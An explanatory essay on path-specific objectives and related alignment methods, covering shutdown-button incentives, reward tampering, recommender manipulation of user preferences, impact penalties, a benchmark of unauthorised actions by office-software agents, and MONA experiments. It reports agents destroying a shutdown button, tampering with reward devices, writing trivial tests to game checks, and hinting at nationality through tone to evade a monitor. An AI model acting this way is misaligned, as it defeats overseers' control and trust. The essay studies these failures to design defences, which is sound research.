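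### What experiments can identify

Even with a clear default, designers may be unable to learn the path-specific effect from any number of experiments. Suppose a site can show new users either news (the default) or videos. Users who return the next day form a habit of visiting, and the site earns 1 from each user who returns and has the habit. The designers regard the habit as delicate. To score videos, they need to know how many users would both return if shown videos and form the habit if shown news.

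There are three equally common types of user, and the designers are considering two theories about them.

| User type | Theory A: returns after news | Theory A: returns after videos | Theory B: returns after news | Theory B: returns after videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |

Under both theories, two thirds of users return after news and one third after videos. An experiment can show each new user only news or only videos, so it cannot distinguish the theories. But under theory A, nobody who returns after videos would have formed the habit after news, so videos score 0. Under theory B, type 1 users meet both conditions, so videos score 1/3.

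The numbers come from a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. They show that the trouble arises whenever some variable between the action and the outcome meets two conditions:

- A route that we kept leads from the action to the variable.
- From the variable to the outcome there is both a route that we kept and a route that we cut.

They call such a variable a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it behaves along one route as if the agent had taken the new action and along the other as if the agent had taken the default. In the example, the witness is whether the user returns, which affects the reward both directly and through the habit. In Pearl's example, it is $Z$.

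Experiments cannot identify the path-specific effect if there is a recanting witness, but they can if there is none and the background terms of different variables are independent. Farquhar and colleagues cite this theorem but reverse it, writing that the effect is unidentifiable if and only if there is *no* recanting witness. Their example, the robust state just after the first action, is a recanting witness, so it fits the original theorem and not their wording. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) also gives the criterion in its original direction.

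Avin and colleagues give a medical example of the difference. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, for which patients take painkillers. Experiments can identify how AZT would affect survival if patients took the same painkillers as they would have without it, but not how it would affect survival if they took the same antibiotics as they would have without it. Pneumonia is a recanting witness because it affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, whereas headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

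For an agent that acts once and collects its reward at the next step, the designers cut only the arrow from the action to the delicate state. No variable in between can be a recanting witness, so experiments are enough. If the agent acts over several steps, the designers must also cut the arrows from the robust state to the delicate state. The robust state normally affects rewards directly as well, which makes it a recanting witness.

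Identification then needs further assumptions. Even without a witness, experiments identify the effect only if we assume that the background terms are independent. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) calls Pearl's independence assumptions stronger than those of the earlier approach. In a simulator the problem disappears, because the designers can run the same user twice with the same background terms, showing news in one run and videos in the other. Avin and colleagues add that the effect is also identifiable in linear models. Outside such cases, the designers may have to settle for an approximation, which could rank the agent's actions wrongly but would still leave no path from the action to the delicate state.

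### Earlier proposals as special cases

Several researchers had already proposed ways of ignoring part of an agent's influence. Farquhar and colleagues show that these proposals differ mainly in what they protect and where they get the default.

The most general of these proposals is Jessica Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), which formalises an idea of Chris Olah's. In one of Taylor's examples, the protected channel is a shutdown button. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. If somebody does, its utility depends on whether it shut down.

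| Action | Is the button pressed? | Utility if not pressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button, for a utility of 9. Taylor's agent evaluates each action as if it had no effect on the button, and takes the button's default state from its own policy. If it always made 10 paperclips, the button would be pressed by default, and shutting down would score higher. If it always shut down, the button would be unpressed by default, and making paperclips would score higher. The only stable policy is to make paperclips half the time and shut down the other half. Both actions then score 5, compared with 2.5 for pressing the button and 4.5 for destroying it.

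The agent no longer has a reason to destroy the button, but its actual utility is always 0, because either it shuts down with the button unpressed or it makes paperclips and someone presses the button. Taking the default from a fixed, trusted policy avoids the circularity. If that policy leaves the button unpressed, for example, the agent makes 10 paperclips.

A commenter on Taylor's post raised another problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone presses the button, and the agent sees the coin. The agent should make a paperclip if the button will be pressed and a staple if not. Taylor's formula draws the state of the button independently of the coin the agent saw, so the agent ignores the coin and makes whichever object is worth more. Pearl's definition avoids this problem because it keeps the background terms the same in both runs, so a coin that lands heads in one also lands heads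 in the other.

Decoupled approval also takes its default from the agent's own policy. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider agents that learn from a supervisor's approval but can tamper with the device that reports it. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other, called the query. The agent learns only from that rating.

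Let $\delta(k)$ be the supervisor's true rating of query $k$, and let $c$ be the amount that tampering adds to the reported rating. The average update to the policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\right] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(k)\right].$$

The last term splits into a product because the tampering depends on the action carried out and not on the query. Its second factor is always zero, because the probabilities of all the queries add up to 1 however the policy changes. Tampering therefore drops out of the average update. This argument holds only if tampering raises the ratings of all queries by the same amount.

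Uesato and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional game about collecting apples, in which the distance between two movable blocks stored the feedback.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate query | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent cannot tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

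The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes. Decoupled approval reduced tampering to that level, which suggests that the remaining tampering was accidental. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from using approval at all, because agents trained with approval do not plan ahead for chances to tamper.

Other proposals protect the agent's reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function starts out favouring rocks. The agent can get this mistake corrected by visiting the user, and it can also change the reward function by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent makes both rocks and diamonds valuable and collects both.

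One solution is to reward the agent according to the reward function that would have resulted from a safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. That function gives more reward for diamonds, so the agent collects diamonds. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the safe policy is a baseline policy. But the agent may ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. It may also have a reason to find out what the reward function would have been, possibly by unwelcome means such as interrogating the user.

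The same paper considers agents that evaluate future outcomes with their current reward function, which amounts to freezing the delicate state. An agent that expects its later decisions to follow whatever reward function it then has will avoid the user and collect rocks, because a correction would make it stop collecting them later. An agent that plans as if its current reward function will govern all its later decisions does not avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds. The first agent's actions can still affect its reward by changing its future reward function, and through that its later decisions. A path-specific objective removes this route by also holding the delicate state at its default for those later decisions.

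These analyses assume that the reward function does not directly affect the rest of the environment. The assumption can fail if, for example, an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Farquhar and colleagues allow for such influence.

The frozen preference model that Everitt and colleagues proposed for recommenders is another frozen state, with the user's tastes as the delicate part. It removes the incentive to influence those tastes only if earlier recommendations did not shape the model's training data, and *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that the causal graph doesn't show whether they did. If they did, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommender's policy, even though the graph shows no path through people's tastes. *Discovering Agents* concludes that such graphs reliably show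 incentives only if no equation, apart from the agent's policy, depends on how the other equations work.

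## What an agent without the intent may still do

An agent trained on a path-specific objective can still affect the delicate state as a side effect, so it is safe only if behaviour that isn't aimed at that state rarely harms it. Farquhar and colleagues call such a state stable. They point out that the earlier proposals they unify also require the state to be stable, though nobody had said so.

### Stability

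They use a puzzle box as a comparison. Someone who knows where to press can easily take the box apart, but fumbling with it at random or using it as a hammer won't open it. Similarly, if a website makes users type out a full command before it deletes a project, few people will delete one by accident, but anyone who wants to delete one still can. A secret password would prevent both accidental and deliberate deletion. Path-specific objectives are meant for systems like the website with the typed command, where accidents are rare but deliberate harm is easy.

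Proving that a state is stable is much harder than proving that it isn't, which a single harmful accident can do. By definition, deliberate influence can easily harm a delicate state, and the same actions would do the same harm if an agent took them for some unrelated reason. So no delicate state is stable under every possible behaviour. At most, one can show that a particular agent's probable behaviour is unlikely to cause harm, which is an empirical question and a matter of degree.

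Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable, because they already withstand pressure from many directions. The program that computes an agent's reward may be stable too if designers can isolate it. But if the posts a user finds most interesting would also radicalise them, a recommender that seeks only clicks will show those posts. This is close to Armstrong and Gorman's objection, since the clicks and the change in opinion carry information about each other.

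### A recommender with unstable users

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each user type has a loyalty, which determines how often its members turn up, and preferences, which determine how likely they are to click on each type of article. At each step, a small neural network chooses articles for 10 users and receives a reward of 1 for each click. Each click makes that user's type more loyal. Users also become slightly more interested in whatever type of article they see.

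The networks learn to predict clicks, and every 10 steps copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful. Under ordinary training, the system gradually attracts predictable users and makes their tastes even more predictable. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they considered it acceptable for a service to try to win loyal users by serving them well. They then changed the score that decides which networks survive so that it no longer rewarded changes in preferences.

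The researchers tried three defaults for users' preferences. One froze the preferences at their starting values, one simulated how they would change under random recommendations, and one assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type of article would grow slightly at each step. For comparison, they ran random recommendations and a method called context-swapping, which moves the networks to different groups of users at every step so that they benefit less from changes they have caused. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and the researchers used 100 random seeds.

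All three versions of the objective reduced preference drift by similar amounts, and the one based on random recommendations did marginally better. Accuracy was about the same as under ordinary training, and training took less than 15% longer. Loyalty changed as much as before, as the researchers intended. Context-swapping looked effective at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommendations more accurate, and preferences drifted more.

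None of the methods stopped the drift. Even random recommendations caused some, because in this simulation seeing an article always increases interest in it. A random recommender shows all 10 types of article, so the effects partly cancel out. An accurate one keeps showing users their favourites, which keeps shifting their interests in the same direction. Some drift is therefore a side effect of recommending well, whatever the training objective. The simulation can't be used to measure how unstable real tastes are, since its designers chose how strongly the simulated users would respond.

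### Side effects outside simulations

Evidence from a live platform suggests that such feedback can be strong. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment with a content moderation campaign. The campaign was meant to promote social good but made the platform more engaging. It changed what users did, the recommender learned from their new behaviour, and some of the effects outlasted the campaign. Here the people running the campaign, not the recommender, caused something they didn't intend.

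*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) looks for unrequested effects when language models use office software. The researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 harmless tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program compared every change the models made with a list of those the user had authorised. Of the 2,211 runs, 15.2% included an unauthorised change. Among the runs that achieved the user's goal, which an ordinary test would have counted as successes, the figure was 12.8%.

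Many of these changes followed ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but acted without asking in 38.8% of these runs. Without the ambiguous requests, the share of successful runs with an unauthorised change falls to 4.1%. Across models, the share of all runs with an unauthorised change ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

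The rate also varied with the environment. It was 9.4% when the item stood alone, 22.1% when it belonged to something larger, such as an email thread or a recurring meeting, and 21.0% when related items existed in other tools. This fits the idea that densely connected environments are less stable, although the tasks may have differed in other ways. The benchmark measures whether actions were authorised, not whether they were harmful or intended. A model that answers a customer and then comments on a linked ticket may well have commented on purpose, to help.

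### Cutting the route through the deaths

Cutting a route at least did no harm in the simulation, but it can do harm in the plane bomber example. Suppose the owner now values the deaths at −150 instead of −50, while the payout is still worth 100 and the shopping trip 1. Bombing is then worth 100 − 150 = −50, so an ordinary agent goes shopping.

Now suppose designers train the agent on a path-specific objective with shopping as the default action. The table shows the total utility each action receives when the designers hold one variable at its default.

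| Held at its default | Score for bombing | Score for shopping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 − 150 = −50 | 1 | Shops |
| Deaths | 100 | 1 | Bombs |
| Explosion | 0 | 1 | Shops |
| Payout | −150 | 1 | Shops |

If the designers protect the deaths, the objective scores bombing as if everyone on board would survive, and the agent bombs the plane. It has no intent to kill anyone, but only its dislike of the deaths had been keeping it from the bombing. Cutting a route removes the reason to avoid a harm along with any reason to cause it. Here the agent could only lose through the deaths, so the cut removed a deterrent and nothing else. (A human owner who reasoned this way could still be guilty of murder, through oblique intent.)

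Protecting the explosion works because the explosion is the means to the payout. If the explosion is held at its default, bombing brings neither money nor deaths, and the owner only misses the shopping trip.

Farquhar and colleagues would presumably not count the deaths as delicate, because a simple penalty of 150 works here. The difficulty arises when a reward contains some useful information about a state but also gives the agent a reason to manipulate that state. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts an example from Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. The paper groups path-specific objectives with others that judge a system's actions by the preferences a person would have had without the system. Without his AI assistant, Derek would keep his ambition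 and never act on it. An assistant trained on such an objective therefore encourages him to write.

Once Derek is a poet, he rates each further step of encouragement at −10, but the objective still uses his old ambition and scores each step highly. The assistant has no incentive to change what Derek wants, and also no reason to stop when he regrets the change. If designers instead used his preferences at each moment, the objective would take his regret into account. But the assistant could then gain by making him easier to please, which is the incentive the designers were trying to remove.

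### Penalties for side effects

An impact penalty discourages an agent from changing its environment, whatever the purpose of the change. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form as

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t).$$

Here $R_{\text{spec}}(s_t)$ is the reward the designers specified for the state at time $t$. The baseline $b_t$ is the state that some default policy, usually doing nothing, would have produced. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

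The penalty's effect depends heavily on the choice of $d$. Relative reachability, for example, measures how many states the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach, so it penalises irreversible changes most. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares it with cruder measures in small grid worlds. One of these penalises the agent only if it can't get back to a baseline state. In one test, no action let the agent return to its starting state, so this penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's behaviour.

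We can add a simple penalty to the original plane case, in which the deaths are worth −50 and bombing is worth 50. Suppose the agent loses $\lambda$ for every variable that differs from what it would have been if the owner had gone shopping. Bombing changes four variables (the explosion, the payout, the deaths and the shopping trip), so it is now worth 50 − 4$\lambda$, and the agent goes shopping if $\lambda$ is above 12.25. This works without anyone identifying the deaths as the problem. But the penalty is the same for the insurer's payment as for the deaths, and a penalty this large would also block any harmless plan that has four effects and is worth less than 50 before the penalty.

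Lindner and colleagues conclude that designers still need to say which effects are bad. This matters most where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, because a strong penalty there stops the agent from doing anything, while a weak one may allow real harm.

The baseline used to measure the agent's impact also causes problems. Doing nothing isn't a safe default for a system driving a car on a motorway. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start can also give it a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a robot is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the robot, so after earning the reward, the robot puts it back on the belt to reduce the penalty.

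Restarting the baseline at every step prevents this, but it also removes some good reasons to undo things. A robot that leaves the house to go shopping may be penalized when it opens the front door, because the wind could then knock over a vase inside. Closing the door would save the vase but would not remove the penalty.

Undoing a change to someone's opinions would be especially worrying. A recommender that had accidentally shifted a user's opinions would have a reason to shift them back, and that is deliberate influence too. A path-specific agent has no such reason, but it would also have no reason to rescue someone it had accidentally pushed into a river.

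The two methods can be combined, and the recommender example shows why this might help. Without the frozen record of tastes, a penalty for shifting tastes would have to exceed 2 to deter nudging, because nudging posts earn 2 more clicks than matching ones. If nudging posts earned 300 clicks in all, the penalty would have to exceed 299. With the frozen record, nudging earns nothing however well it works, so the penalty has to outweigh only the clicks the agent gives up by avoiding sensational posts. Those posts earn 1 more click than matching ones, so a penalty just above 1 is enough.

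The combination suits cases where designers know that a large change to the delicate state would be bad but can't say which of its values are best. But adding the penalty restores a path from the agent's action through the delicate state to the agent's score. The baseline should therefore restart at every step, which leaves the agent no reason to correct earlier changes.

A complete ban on influence would often be too strict. Carroll and colleagues consider an objective that requires people's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing. Some influence is also welcome, as when someone uses a tutor or a therapy chatbot. A penalty based only on the size of a change can't distinguish beneficial changes, such as those from education, from harmful ones, such as an obsession. In *Constructive Alignment*,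 Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that designers should regulate how AI systems shape people's preferences over time instead of treating those preferences as fixed. They want people to endorse the changes on reflection.

### What the designers need to know

The simulated recommender was an easy case because its designers had written every equation. In a real service, they would first have to decide what the variables are, and they could infer users' beliefs only from clicks.

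The default is a further problem because a recommender has no neutral way to choose posts. Showing them at random, by date or as last year's system did would each change users' tastes in a different way, and the designers' choice of default determines which of these changes the objective protects.

The standard for success also depends on the moral choice of what to protect. Someone more worried about compulsive use than about changes in taste might have protected how often people return, and would then have judged the simulation's unchanged growth in loyalty a failure.

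### Cutting off the future

*MONA*, a project that Farquhar also led, cuts causal paths according to time. Its method rewards each action only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval, so designers needn't decide which later states are delicate.

*MONA* tests the method on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in two settings. In the first, the model writes 10 tests for a programming problem and then a program, and its reward for the program is the share of those tests that the program passes. Another model rates whether the tests are correct, but not whether they cover the problem. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained 10 models with each method. They also told the model to be a bad programmer so that training would have room to improve it.

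With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test 10 times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Models trained this way scored well in training but badly on a separate set of good tests. Models trained with the new method had lower training scores but wrote programs that did better on the separate tests. Both groups received the same ratings, but when a model wrote its tests, the new method gave it no credit for making its later program easier to write.

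In the second setting, the model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. In the invented data, comparing the applicant's income with their expenses gives the right answer 70% of the time, while going by their nationality gives the right answer every time. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary.

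Ordinary training produced models that scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. They had learned to describe applicants more or less favourably depending on nationality. To check this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. These models' performance fell sharply, which shows that nationality was affecting their decisions. Models trained with the new method scored about 0.4, and the change made little difference to their performance.

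The problem came back in another version, where approval depended on outcomes. The researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used that decision as the approval for the summary. The trained model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, and the fixed copy responded to the hints. An overseer therefore has to base approval on the predicted results of an action rather than its actual results.

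The method doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns memorised answers. It also removes the agent's own reason to avoid later harm, just as protecting the deaths did for the plane's owner. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that can show clickbait, which wins clicks now but loses users' trust in the site. A system that looks only one step ahead shows clickbait every time, while one that looks further ahead stops because it counts the later losses. Under the new method, the overseer has to foresee such losses and withhold approval.

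*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up, is mainly about the quality of the overseer's judgement. Camera Dropbox is a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the game. The agent can get more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. Heath's first two rows come from data released with the original experiments, and the third is the best result from training with an approval signal learned from examples.

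| Training | Blocks the camera and cheats | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| Ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never cheated, but it rarely did anything useful. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Training also lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of Heath's results come from single runs. With longer training, the agent might learn to do the task or to block the camera.
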